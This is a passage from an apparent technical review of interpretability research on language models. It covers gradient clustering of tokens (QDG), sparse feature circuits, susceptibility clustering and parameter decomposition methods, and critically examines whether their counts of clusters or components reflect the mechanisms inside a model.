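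All ten models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying and simple cases of working out what a pronoun refers to came early, followed by changing letter case, then word endings, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 even for Amber and Crystal, which are similar in size but were trained mainly on natural language and on code, respectively.

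The agreement was much weaker when the paper used a relative threshold, such as half of each model's own best accuracy on the task. The mean correlation fell to about 0.5, and the lowest was 0.08. The paper attributes this to weak models, which can reach half of their own poor best score very early without being able to do the task. This is reasonable, but it means that the consistent order partly reflects task difficulty. Tasks that a model never learned shared last place in its ordering, so two models could agree simply because both failed on the same hard tasks.

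The evidence that simple skills come first is mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than any of its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one of two components, and in 3 before both. The scoring alone should produce some agreement with the simple-first order. If a model solves a composite task in two sequential steps and independently gets each right 85% of the time, it will get both right only 72% of the time. At that point the components have passed the 80% threshold and the composite has not.

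The exceptions are therefore more informative. The three strongest all involve finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole sentences, while the composite versions used single words, so the simple version may just have been harder. Alternatively, models may handle some composites by a separate route, in which case a researcher who had found circuits for both components would still have missed the mechanism for the combination.

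The paper also compared how the models represent the tasks internally. For each task, it averaged the model's internal activity just before a correct answer over many prompts to get a single vector. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves. The paper used this similarity to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, without testing the model on that task. The predicted curves explained between 68% and 84% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model.

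These predictions relied heavily on other composite tasks. When the paper used only simple tasks, the average error rose from about 11 percentage points to 24. Composites apparently share something that their components lack, perhaps an ability to apply one operation to the result of another. If so, there could be far fewer mechanisms than combinations, as in Arora and Goyal's account of skills. But the vectors can't show whether each task has a single mechanism, because averaging over prompts would hide any differences between the mechanisms a model uses on different examples of the same task.

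## Clustering tokens by their gradients

Loss curves show when a network improves on a token, but reveal little about which parts of the network are responsible. Michaud and colleagues therefore looked for quanta inside the network, using a method they call Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). It takes tokens that the network predicts well and groups those whose gradients point in similar directions. Ideally, each group would contain the tokens that depend on one quantum.

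They considered two simpler ways to group tokens. Grouping by the token that comes next puts together cases with little in common, since a comma may follow "however", separate items in a list, or come between a city and its country. Grouping by the last few words before the token doesn't work for predictions that depend on much earlier text.

### The steps of the method

1. Choose a set of tokens, each with the text that comes before it.
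2. For each token i, compute the gradient g(i) of the network's loss on that token.
3. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
4. For every pair of tokens, multiply the two normalised gradients entry by entry and add up the products. The sum, C(i,j), is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
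5. Convert each cosine to an angular similarity, S(i,j) = 1 − arccos(C(i,j))/π, which runs from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
6. Apply spectral clustering to these similarities, with a number of clusters fixed in advance.

Spectral clustering treats the tokens as points joined by links whose strengths are the similarities between tokens. It looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities, which give each token a short list of coordinates, and then assigns each token to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. Link strengths can't be negative, which is why the conversion in step 5 is needed.

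As an example, take a network with only three parameters and four tokens with these gradients:

- A: (3, 4, 0)
- B: (0.4, 0.3, 0)
- C: (0, 0, 5)
- D: (0, 3, 4)

B's gradient is a tenth as long as the others, but normalising removes this difference. A becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Their angular similarity is therefore 1 − 16/180, or 0.91.

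| Pair | Cosine | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.50 |
| B and D | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| C and D | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If a researcher asks for two clusters, the method puts A with B and C with D. D's gradient also overlaps with A's, but the clusters don't show this. The overlap might occur because predicting D takes both the mechanism behind A and the one behind C. If the researcher asks for three clusters, the method puts C and D in separate clusters.

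### What gradients have to do with mechanisms

A small training step of size η on token A changes the loss on token B by about −η·(g(A)·g(B)), where g(A) and g(B) are the gradients before normalising. In the example, a step on A with η = 0.001 lowers the loss on A by 0.025, on B by 0.0024 and on D by 0.012, and leaves the loss on C unchanged. Similar gradients therefore mean that training on one token would also lower the loss on the other, as we would expect if the network used the same mechanism for both.

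Suppose a layer multiplies an incoming vector by a matrix of weights. The gradient for those weights depends on the incoming vector and on an error signal, which measures how the loss would change if the layer's output changed. At a single position in the text, the cosine between two tokens' gradients for this matrix is the cosine between their incoming vectors multiplied by the cosine between their error signals. If both cosines are 0.9, the result is 0.81, and if either is zero, the result is zero. The gradients are therefore similar only if the layer receives similar information in both cases and its output would need a similar correction. A transformer's gradient sums contributions from many positions, so the rule is not exact for a whole text.

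Tokens that share a mechanism will often meet both conditions, because the same components are active and affect the prediction in the same way. But a weight's gradient measures how changing the weight would affect the loss, not how much the weight contributes now. A weight of zero contributes nothing to the prediction but can still have a large gradient if increasing it would help. Two tokens may therefore have similar gradients because the same change would improve both predictions, even if the network currently uses different mechanisms to make them.

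### 400 clusters in the smallest Pythia model

Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to 10,000 tokens from the test portion of The Pile. They used only the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million non-embedding parameters, because the gradients are large. Ten thousand vectors with 19 million entries each would fill about 760 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and there are about 50 million pairs to compare. The calculation took a few hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

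They kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), so the model gave the right token a probability above 90%. They reasoned that if a model can't predict a token, there may be no mechanism to find, and that tokens with very low loss are more likely to be monogenic.

They also removed a token if it and the two tokens before it had appeared together earlier in the text, since the model could have copied it. They describe this as a rough filter. Copied tokens were very common, and QDG had not grouped them together well in early trials.

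Michaud and colleagues computed the gradient using only the parameters in the attention layers and the MLPs. They left out the embedding parameters and the unembedding parameters, which turn the network's final vector into a prediction, because both are numerous and may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. They also left out the parameters for layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network, because in toy experiments these seemed to contain less information about the clusters.

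They asked for 400 clusters, which would average 25 tokens each. In one cluster, the tokens continued a numerical sequence, and the correct numbers differed between examples. In another, the model predicted a line break in text with lines of limited length. In *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud explained that the model has to count the length of earlier lines to do this. That is an inference from the examples, since the cluster does not show how the model counts. Researchers later traced the counting mechanism in a larger model.

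Most clusters were simpler, with the same predicted token throughout, usually for a recognisable reason. One consisted of "t" after "don'", and another of commas after "however". The second is much narrower than a cluster of all commas, so the gradients must contain some information besides the predicted token.

Other clusters were incoherent. In the interview, Michaud called some of them junk and spoke loosely of perhaps 200 that might be useful. The proportion of useful clusters is difficult to check because, as *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) points out, the 2023 paper does not include the full set.

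Some junk would be unavoidable even if the quantization model were exactly right. In the earlier example of a million quanta with α at 0.083, about a third of 10,000 tokens would not share a quantum with any other token in the sample. A network this small presumably has fewer quanta, so the proportion would be lower, but the method still has to put such tokens in a cluster.

Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They again sorted 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters, but accepted any token with a loss below 1 bit, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability above 50%. Many clusters matched stock patterns in the stories, such as "time" after "Once upon a", a comma after an opening phrase like "A few moments later", or a quotation mark where someone starts to speak.

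In a more interesting cluster, the model had to choose the right noun, such as "wagon" or "letter", from things the story had already mentioned. The answers varied from story to story, but the kind of prediction was the same. The model might predict these tokens using a shared mechanism for keeping track of objects. It might also be copying, because the noun usually appears earlier in the passage in the published examples, and Michaud and colleagues do not mention a copying filter for this run.

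### Cluster sizes and the power law

If each cluster corresponded to one quantum, its size would show how often the model used that quantum. Pythia's scaling curve gives an α of 0.083, so the cluster sizes should then fall on a line of slope −(α+1), or about −1.08, on a rank-frequency plot.

Michaud and colleagues had no independent reason to prefer 400 clusters, so they repeated the clustering with many different numbers of clusters and plotted all the curves together. Each curve's slope depends on the number of clusters and on where it is measured, but the curves' outer edge, or envelope, was fairly straight between ranks 100 and 1,000, with a slope of about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and concluded that the result was compatible with −1.08.

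With an uncertainty of 0.2, the slope could be between −1.04 and −1.44, which puts α between 0.04 and 0.44. By the formula for excess loss, a network would need about 110 quanta for 90% of the possible gain if α is 0.44, and more than 10²⁴ if α is 0.04. The measurement is therefore too imprecise to show whether the tail of rare quanta is long enough to matter in practice.

The expected slope is uncertain too, because the α estimate of 0.083 is probably too low. The refitted Chinchilla exponent for parameters, 0.348, would imply a slope of −1.35, closer to the measured −1.24.

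A slope near −1 might also have nothing to do with quanta, because word frequencies have a similar slope. If most clusters contain a single predicted token, their sizes partly reflect how common those tokens are. Grouping purely by the predicted token could produce a similar line. The slope of that line would depend on which tokens passed the filters, so the similarity doesn't show that word frequencies explain the result, but nobody reported the comparison that would rule this out.

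The choice of ranks is also a problem, because the slope is fitted to the part of the curve where the groups are small and the clustering is least reliable. If a network had 1,000 quanta with the expected frequencies, the 99 most common would account for about three-quarters of the sample, but the fit leaves all of them out. The thousandth quantum would apply to about one token in 10,000, too few to form a group.

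Because of the filters, a cluster's size is its share of the tokens that the model already predicts with over 90% confidence and could not easily have copied, rather than of all tokens. Skills that usually lead to confident predictions, such as predicting the "t" in "don't", are therefore overrepresented. The sample also excludes the badly predicted tokens that contribute most to the scaling curve, so it cannot be used to determine how skills are distributed among them.

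### Testing the method on known clusters

Michaud and colleagues also tried QDG on multitask sparse parity, with 500 subtasks and α = 0.4, which makes the true slope −1.4. They took 10,000 examples on which a network with 500 hidden neurons had near-zero loss, and used the gradients for all of its parameters.

On average, examples of the same subtask had more similar gradients than examples of different subtasks. The answer to a parity problem is always 0 or 1, so sorting examples only by their answers would produce just two groups. The greater similarity within subtasks is the best evidence in the 2023 study that gradients reflect which task a network is doing. However, the study reports average similarities and cluster sizes, not how often a cluster matched a subtask.

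The cluster sizes were less accurate. The envelope had a slope of about −1.1 instead of −1.4, although each example belonged to exactly one subtask. Having few examples of the rarer subtasks may partly explain the error. At these frequencies, 10,000 random examples would include about 3,450 of the most common subtask, but only five or six of the hundredth most common and, on average, fewer than one of the rarest.

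In the parity test, QDG gave a slope close to −1.08 when the true slope was −1.4, so it was too shallow by about 0.3. If QDG made the same error on Pythia, where it measured −1.24, the true slope would be about −1.5, further from the expected −1.08. The error may well be different in a language model, so there is little point in correcting the measurement by this amount. But the parity test does make the agreement between −1.24 and −1.08 less impressive.

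To estimate the error in general, Michaud and colleagues simulated gradients for 1,000 known subtasks, with 1,000 tokens in the most common subtask and progressively fewer in the others. Each subtask had a random central vector, and each token's gradient was that vector plus random noise. When the subtask sizes fell with a slope of −1, the simulation produced about 7,000 gradients, and half the subtasks had only one token.

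They tried several combinations of dimension, noise and number of clusters to see which best imitated the curves from Pythia. The best match had 1,000 dimensions and noise with twice the spread of the central vectors. With that much noise, two gradients from the same subtask have an average cosine of only about 1/(1 + 2²), or 0.2, compared with zero for unrelated subtasks. If real gradients behave like this, tokens that use the same quantum have gradients only slightly more similar than those of tokens that don't.

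With these settings, Michaud and colleagues varied the true slope from −0.8 to −1.5 and measured the envelope's slope each time. Steeper distributions generally gave steeper envelopes, but the estimates were off by around 0.2, which they used as the minimum uncertainty for Pythia.

The simulation is an easy test in some respects. Each simulated token has one subtask and the noise is random, so the test leaves out tokens that depend on several quanta and similarities that arise because two tokens have the same answer. The error was larger in the parity experiment, even though its tasks were also discrete.

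### What similar gradients show

Predictions with the same right answer tend to have similar gradients even when the mechanisms behind them differ. Suppose the right token is a comma and the model gives it a probability of 0.92. The error signal at the output is then −0.08 for the comma and a total of +0.08 for all the other tokens. The cosine between the error signals of any two predictions is at least 0.5 if they have the same right answer and at most 0.5 if they don't. The signals are therefore already grouped by answer before they reach the layers that QDG examines.

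The error signals change as they pass back through the network, so these limits do not hold exactly in earlier layers. Leaving out the unembedding gradients does not remove the effect, because the signals pass through the unembedding weights before reaching any other layer.

This bias can distort a count of mechanisms in either direction. QDG may merge two mechanisms if both produce the same token on similar text, and it may split one mechanism that produces many different tokens. Induction is an example of the second problem, since an induction head can copy any token, and QDG had trouble grouping copied tokens. Michaud and colleagues do not explain why, but the variety of copied tokens is a likely cause. A method that made a separate cluster for every commonly copied word could give a count of hundreds of mechanisms where researchers have found one or two.

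QDG sometimes groups tokens with different answers, as in the number-sequence cluster and the TinyStories nouns. It also produced a cluster specific to line breaks in text with limited line length, even though line breaks can come at the end of a paragraph or after a heading. So the clusters often reflect more than the answer, but the examples don't show whether a cluster has one mechanism or several.

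The number of clusters isn't evidence about the network's structure either, because the researchers chose it. If they had asked for 800, the method would have returned 800, and some coherent-looking groups would have split into smaller ones that might have looked coherent too. Without a transfer test like the one in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, we can't tell which divisions correspond to anything in the network.

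QDG also puts every token in exactly one cluster, which suits monogenic tokens but not the apparently polygenic majority. If predicting a token requires both grammar and a fact, its gradient mixes the two, and the stronger one will probably determine its cluster. Kangaslahti and colleagues had a similar problem when they grouped tokens by their whole loss curves and missed the skill of carrying digits. The low-loss filter was partly meant to avoid mixed tokens, but a model can also be very confident about a token because several mechanisms support the same prediction.

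The most important missing evidence is causal. Michaud and colleagues did not disable the components associated with a cluster to test whether the model then failed on that cluster's tokens but still predicted others. Showing that training on a cluster improves its predictions would not be a substitute, because when tokens have similar gradients, a small training step on one necessarily helps the others. Comparing the clusters with a random division of the tokens would also be useful. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, which clusters examples by how much each component contributes to the prediction, included such a comparison, and only the clearest differences in mechanism stood out from the random division.

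QDG therefore shows that even a very small language model does many different things when it predicts text confidently, and that clustering its gradients can recover some of them without labels. It does not measure how many circuits the whole model has or how many any one behaviour needs. The 400 clusters, even the good ones, may not each have their own circuit.

Michaud later pointed out in the interview that the clustering method puts each token in exactly one cluster, so discrete groups are not evidence of discrete quanta. He also called the plot of cluster sizes messy and the power law a very tentative result.

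In a December 2023 talk, Michaud said that some of the clusters were suggestive but not all were meaningful. He presented them mainly as a way of deciding what to investigate. Interpretability researchers usually start with a component and ask what it does, or pick a behaviour and look for its circuit. He hoped that a method like QDG, applied to the whole range of text, could automatically find suitable behaviours for researchers to trace to their circuits.

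## Later groupings and decompositions of language models

QDG assigns every token to exactly one cluster, the researchers chose the number of clusters, and nobody tested the clusters by disabling parts of the network. Later methods change at least one of these things. Some group features or pieces of the weights instead of tokens, so a single prediction can depend on several groups.

### A circuit for every cluster

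In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues, including Michaud, automated both finding behaviours and tracing their circuits. They worked with Pythia-70M, the same model QDG had used (its 70 million parameters include the embeddings).

They first clustered contexts, the passages of text from which the model predicts the next token. To describe what happens inside the model on each context, they tried its activations, the activations of sparse autoencoder features, estimates of how much each of these contributes to the prediction, and, as in QDG, the gradient with respect to the parameters.

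For everything except parameter gradients, they applied spectral clustering to 8,192 contexts. They set the number of clusters to whichever value gave the most clusters with more than one context. This rule means the researchers don't choose the number themselves, but it favours small clusters. The result also depends on the sample size, since 8,192 contexts can form at most 4,096 clusters of two or more.

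For the parameter gradients, they used 100,000 contexts, and comparing every pair would have required about 5 billion comparisons. They therefore compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by adding and subtracting randomly chosen entries, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. They then clustered the compressed gradients with k-means, a simpler method that does not compare every pair. Whichever description they used, each context ended up in only one cluster.

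Marks and colleagues then looked for the features behind each cluster's predictions. They could have set one feature at a time to zero and measured how much the loss rose. But the autoencoders had more than 600,000 features in total, although many never became active in tests, so they estimated the effects from gradients instead. For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 2, and the loss falls by 0.3 nats for each unit of activation. Removing the feature should then raise the loss by about 0.6 nats. Because the slope may change between the feature's actual value and zero, Marks and colleagues averaged it over ten points in that range.

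They averaged these estimates over all the contexts in a cluster and kept the features above a threshold. This gave them circuits for thousands of clusters, but the averaging can hide rare mechanisms. If removing a feature raises the loss by 2 nats on a tenth of the contexts and doesn't change it on the rest, the average effect is 0.2 nats, which is below the threshold of 0.4 they used for one of their main examples. A cluster's circuit may therefore leave out the tail of mechanisms that the quantization model predicts, even if some contexts in the cluster depend on them.

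### Inside cluster 382

That example was cluster 382, in which the model continues a sequence. QDG had found a similar cluster but could not show whether the model used one mechanism or several. When a text has the headings "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3", followed by another "Chapter", the model has to find the last number and work out what comes after it to predict "4".

In the circuit, the first features to respond are specific to number tokens such as "3". Later features represent the number more abstractly and also respond to "iii" and "Three". Two other kinds of feature work out the next item. Narrow induction features detect a repeated word and copy the particular number that followed it last time, and one of them does this only for 3. General succession features turn an item into the next one, and work for many numbers and letters. The two kinds combine to produce a feature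 in layer 5 that predicts 4 after 3 in lists of this form.

The example also shows a weakness in filters for copied tokens. Marks and colleagues removed any context whose last token had already appeared in the text followed by the correct answer. "Chapter 4" has not appeared before, so this context passes the filter, even though the model uses a form of induction to make the prediction.

They describe the cluster as a union of distinct mechanisms. But the narrow induction features and the succession features work together on the same prediction, so they could also count as two steps of one mechanism. The number of narrow mechanisms is also unclear. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied can copy any token, and one such head could produce a different feature for each number it copies. The narrow features would then be different outputs of one mechanism. Sparse autoencoders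 also tend to split features into narrower ones as their dictionaries grow, so some of the narrowness may come from the autoencoder.

The case for two mechanisms is stronger in cluster 475, where the next token is always the "to" that comes before a verb. In sentences such as "They were excited to", the model uses features that detect verbs and adjectives that "to" can follow directly. In sentences such as "They asked us to", it uses features that detect the object of the verb. Both routes start with features for verbs that often take an infinitive, such as "remember" and "require", and both affect the output in layer 5 without fully merging. A circuit traced only on sentences like the first would therefore miss the second route.

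The clustering has apparently merged two mechanisms that produce the same token in similar text, which is also a risk with QDG. A simple test would be to disable the features for one mechanism and check whether the model fails on the kind of sentence that mechanism handles but not on the other kind. The published account relies on estimated effects and on the researchers' interpretation of the features.

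Marks and colleagues tested circuits more thoroughly on tasks they had chosen themselves. For subject–verb agreement, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, except in the first layers, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Across four sentence structures, fewer than 100 features and error terms (the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to capture) generally accounted for most of the performance. However, the circuit of 86 that they interpreted by hand accounted for only 21%.

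The agreement circuit for sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb shared over 85% of its features with the circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase in that position. Both overlapped less with the circuits for sentences in which the verb directly follows its subject. In this small model, the four grammatical structures therefore need more than one circuit but probably fewer than four.

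In another experiment, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to the profession and disabled them. On balanced data, accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 62% to 88%, and the classifier's agreement with the person's gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance.

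These results show that feature circuits can identify parts of a model that matter, but not that the automatically discovered clusters correspond to mechanisms. Marks and colleagues leave evaluating those clusters and their circuits as an open problem.

### Groups of features that recur

If circuits share parts, the number of circuits exceeds the number of separate things the network has learned to do. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) look for such shared parts. They start from a practical problem. A feature circuit may contain hundreds of features, and researchers usually sort these by hand into groups with similar meanings, called supernodes.

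To automate the sorting, they describe each feature by the contexts in which it is most active. They then calculate how far one feature's contexts would have to move, in a space made from the model's activations, to match another feature's. Features a short distance apart go into the same supernode. This method uses more information than comparing the features' directions, and it can match features from different layers.

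They tested it on circuits from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They reduced circuits of 50 features to 5 supernodes and circuits of 200 features to 20, so the researchers again set the number of groups. A separate language model described what half of a supernode's features had in common, then tried to pick out the other half from a mixture. It was right 60% to 64% of the time for Gemma-2-2B and 69% to 74% for GPT-2 small. The supernodes' meanings are therefore recognisable, but far from perfectly so.

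Cao and colleagues then built many circuits for similar tasks, compressed each one, and grouped features that often ended up in the same supernode. For circuits that continue numbered sequences, as in cluster 382, they show two recurring groups, one that detects opening brackets and one made up of induction features. A model that continues many kinds of list could therefore reuse the same induction features and need only a few more for each kind.

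The grouping depends on when features are active, not on how they affect the prediction, so features that are active in similar contexts may be grouped together even if they do different jobs. Cao and colleagues assume that features repeatedly grouped into the same supernode have the same function. A direct test would be to remove one of these groups and see whether performance drops on every task whose circuit includes it. Some overlap between the circuits is also likely because they came from similar tasks.

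### Susceptibility clusters

*Towards Spectroscopy*, from January 2026, returns to clustering tokens but uses a measure called susceptibility instead of gradients. The idea is to disturb one component of the network, such as an attention head, and see which predictions worsen most. Suppose a small disturbance to a head raises the mean loss by 0.1. If it raises the loss on one token by 0.5 and leaves the loss on another unchanged, the first prediction depends on that head more than average and the second less.

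The researchers repeat this with many small random changes to the weights, chosen so that changes with a low overall loss are more likely. A token's susceptibility for a component is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in mean loss caused by changing that component, ℓ is the loss on the token and L is the mean loss. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. A strongly negative susceptibility therefore means that the token suffers more than average when the component is disturbed. The same number also approximates how the component would respond if the token became slightly more common in the training data.

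The main experiment used Pythia-14M, which is smaller than any of the language models in the 2023 study. The researchers divided it into 32 components, so each token has 32 susceptibilities, whereas a QDG gradient has about 19 million entries. They sampled 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of The Pile, and linked each token to the 45 others with the most similar susceptibilities.

To find a cluster, they start from a random token and simulate a walk that follows the links and occasionally jumps back to the start. They rank tokens by how often the walk visits them and cut the ranking where the group above the cut has the fewest links to the rest, relative to its total links. They discard groups of fewer than 20 tokens and groups that include nearly every token the walk reached, which are part of a dense central mass. Then they start again from another token.

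This produced 510 clusters. The number wasn't fixed in advance, but it depends on settings such as the minimum size and the number of links. Each token belongs to at most one cluster. The clusters contain 976 tokens on average, so together they cover about 64% of the sample. The method can leave the other tokens unclustered, which is an advantage over QDG.

The clusters depend on more than the next token. An asterisk falls into one of two clusters when it means multiplication and a third when it marks italic text. Different tokens can also share a cluster. One cluster contains various letters used as variable names after a multiplication sign, and another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would". Newlines in text with limited line length have their own cluster, as in the 2023 study.

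The evidence that the clusters are coherent is weaker than the main text suggests. The main text describes an evaluation of 30 randomly selected clusters, but the corresponding appendix reports an evaluation of 30 random examples from each of the 12 clusters that the paper uses as illustrations. Only some of these 12 were chosen at random. In seven of them, including all the randomly chosen ones, more than 90% of the examples fit the cluster's description. This is encouraging, but the 12 clusters are only about 2% of the total, so the result does not establish how many of the other 498 are equally coherent.

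Some coherent clusters may also duplicate each other. The published list has two clusters for the full stop after "U.S" in legal documents, two for the word "States" after "United", and two for a row of tildes between comments on the same website. The clusters in each pair may differ in context in ways that the short descriptions leave out, or the method may have split one pattern in two. Merging such pairs would reduce the total number of clusters.

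The total also depends on how the researchers disturb the weights. When they used plain random noise, which ignores the loss, the same procedure on the same network and tokens found only 288 clusters, just over half as many as before. It also no longer separated opening quotation marks from closing ones.

The researchers found fewer clusters in larger models, with 358 in a Pythia model with 31 million parameters and 249 in one with 1.4 billion. If each cluster were a quantum, this would contradict the quantization model, which predicts that larger networks have more quanta. But the researchers suggest that their method becomes less sensitive in larger models, because the weights are harder to sample and because a network that responds to more patterns may have less sharply separated clusters. When they measured susceptibilities in the larger models, most of the original 510 clusters still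 held together, so the patterns had not disappeared.

They also compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active at the relevant token, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of the cluster's examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a match, and most of the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. Two quite different methods therefore pick out some of the same patterns. However, the three autoencoders had about 98,000 features between them, so at most 0.3% of the features matched a cluster.

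The paper makes no such numerical comparison with QDG. It notes that gradient clusters and susceptibility clusters would be formally related under a simplifying assumption about the loss, but it does not cluster the same tokens by both methods.

Some of the clusters cover successive steps in a broader behaviour. To write HTML, the code behind web pages, a model has to open a tag, name it, add attributes, close the bracket and later write a matching closing tag. The researchers list 17 clusters for these steps. Writing HTML would need at least 17 mechanisms if each cluster had its own. But several of the clusters cover the same step, such as the opening bracket, and nobody has tested whether they rely on different parts of the network.

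The theory behind the method allows for polygenic tokens, which follow for more than one reason, but the current clustering does not. The theory describes text as a mixture of patterns, called modes, and a token's susceptibilities as a weighted sum of the network's responses to all of them. A token that follows for two reasons would lie between two clusters, or join the cluster for the stronger pattern. The researchers suggest that dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, might separate the patterns better.

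### Dividing up the weights

POLCA lets a token belong to several groups by splitting its loss curve, while parameter decomposition does so by splitting the network's weights. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. APD looks for parts, each the same size and shape as the whole network, that add up to the original weights. The parts should be as simple as possible, and most should be unnecessary on any given input.

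If a layer receives two numbers and doubles both, we can write its weights as the sum of two parts. One part doubles the first number and outputs zero for the second, and the other does the reverse. For the input (1, 0), the first part gives (2, 0) and the second gives (0, 0), so only the first is needed. For the input (1, 1), both parts are needed.

We could also divide the layer differently. One part could output the sum of the two numbers in both positions, while the other outputs their difference in the first position and minus their difference in the second. For (1, 0), these parts give (1, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (2, 0), so both are needed. The first division is better if one of the numbers is usually zero, because it then uses fewer parts per input, while the second is better if the inputs are usually (1, 1) or (1, −1). The weights are the same in both cases, so the mechanisms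 the method finds depend on the data as well as on the network.

Unlike QDG, which assumes one mechanism per token, this approach allows any number of parts to be necessary for a token. The parts also describe the network's existing weights, whereas the gradients QDG uses describe changes to the weights that would improve a prediction.

APD needs a great deal of memory and compute because every part has its own full set of weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq and colleagues, reduces both by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. A rank-one matrix measures its input along one direction and outputs the result along another. A full matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, the size in GPT-2 small's MLPs, takes 2.4 million numbers to describe, while a rank-one matrix of the same size takes only 3,840.

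A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate more jobs than the layer has neurons. This is necessary if the network uses the same neurons for several jobs. Because a mechanism may also span several matrices, the researchers then group subcomponents that tend to be active together. The number of mechanisms depends partly on how often two subcomponents must be active together to count as part of the same mechanism.

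The method trains a small auxiliary network to predict how important each subcomponent is for a given input. During training, it removes random amounts of the subcomponents that this network rates as unimportant and penalises any change in the output. The method therefore finds its units partly by intervening on the model, whereas with clusters of tokens, intervention would be a separate test afterwards.

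Bushnaq and colleagues worked mainly with toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to language models with a method called VPD. One of its two main changes is that VPD searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage, in addition to trying random ones. This is a stricter test because subcomponents that look unnecessary under most random removals may still matter in particular combinations, as when two mechanisms back each other up.

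The other change is a penalty, the frequency-minimality loss, that encourages a simpler decomposition. Parameter decomposition could in principle test the quantization model's power law directly, by counting how often each mechanism is necessary in ordinary text. But if the penalty favours particular frequencies, researchers would have to show that it did not produce the distribution they measured.

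*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) compares VPD with its own method, ASPD, which uses the network's activations to guide the decomposition. It covers one weight matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, an Alibaba model with about 8 billion parameters. The decompositions use 24,576 components for the GPT-2 matrix and 36,864 for each of the others, with about 32 active at a time. The experiments also test whether editing individual components changes the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

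These totals are settings rather than findings. All the methods in the comparison use the same totals, and 24,576 is exactly 32 times the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The average of 32 active components is also a setting, so it doesn't measure how many mechanisms a typical token needs.

A decomposition may also be much larger than the network it explains. If each component is a rank-one matrix, describing 24,576 of them takes 40 times as many numbers as the GPT-2 matrix. However, only about 32 matter at a time, and describing those takes about 5% as many numbers as the matrix. This makes individual predictions easier to study, but does not shorten a complete list of the network's mechanisms.

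### Why the counts differ

| Source | What it groups | Can a token depend on several groups? | Number of groups | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues (QDG) | Tokens, by gradient | No | 400 | Researchers' choice |
| Marks and colleagues | Contexts, by activations, estimated effects or gradients | No, though its circuit has many features | Thousands | For most methods, a rule that favours many small clusters |
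| Cao and colleagues | Features within circuits | Yes | 5 or 20 supernodes per circuit | Researchers' choice |
| *Towards Spectroscopy* | Tokens, by response to disturbed weights | No | 510 | Clustering procedure and its settings |
| *Weights Read and Write Features* | Pieces of one weight matrix | Yes, about 32 at a time | 24,576 or 36,864 | Researchers' choice |

These numbers come from different models and samples, and most of them depend directly on a researcher's decision. They are also counts of different things. A cluster is a set of predictions, a feature is a direction in the activations, and a component is a piece of the weights. For these reasons, the numbers are not increasingly accurate estimates of how many mechanisms a language model has.

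Different methods divide the continuation of lists in different ways, and all of their descriptions could be true of one network with one mechanism for continuing lists. Marks and colleagues have a single cluster for number sequences, but its circuit includes general succession features and several narrow induction features. Cao and colleagues find two groups of features that recur in circuits for such sequences. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, the labels in multiple-choice questions alone take up three clusters, with one for "a", one for "b" and one for "c" and "d". A parameter decomposition would need at least one component in every weight matrix that contributes to continuing lists.

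We also cannot convert one count into another by a fixed factor. Cluster 475 combines two routes to the same token, so the number of clusters can be too low. The duplicates among the 510 susceptibility clusters suggest that it can also be too high. The main risk with components is overcounting, because one mechanism may consist of many components. Researchers can correct for these errors only by testing which groups the network uses independently, and the results may differ between behaviours.

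For a broad behaviour, the total number of groups matters less than the number its examples need. A researcher could use a decomposition to test for a long tail by adding varied examples and counting the distinct components that are necessary for at least one of them. This count cannot exceed the total number of components, so a plateau would be informative only if it came well below that limit.

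## Feature dictionaries and circuits traced in detail

Researchers set the number of features in a sparse autoencoder, but they don't choose which concepts those features stand for. If features corresponded to quanta, a small dictionary of features should contain the common quanta, and a larger dictionary should add rarer ones.

### Features for rare concepts

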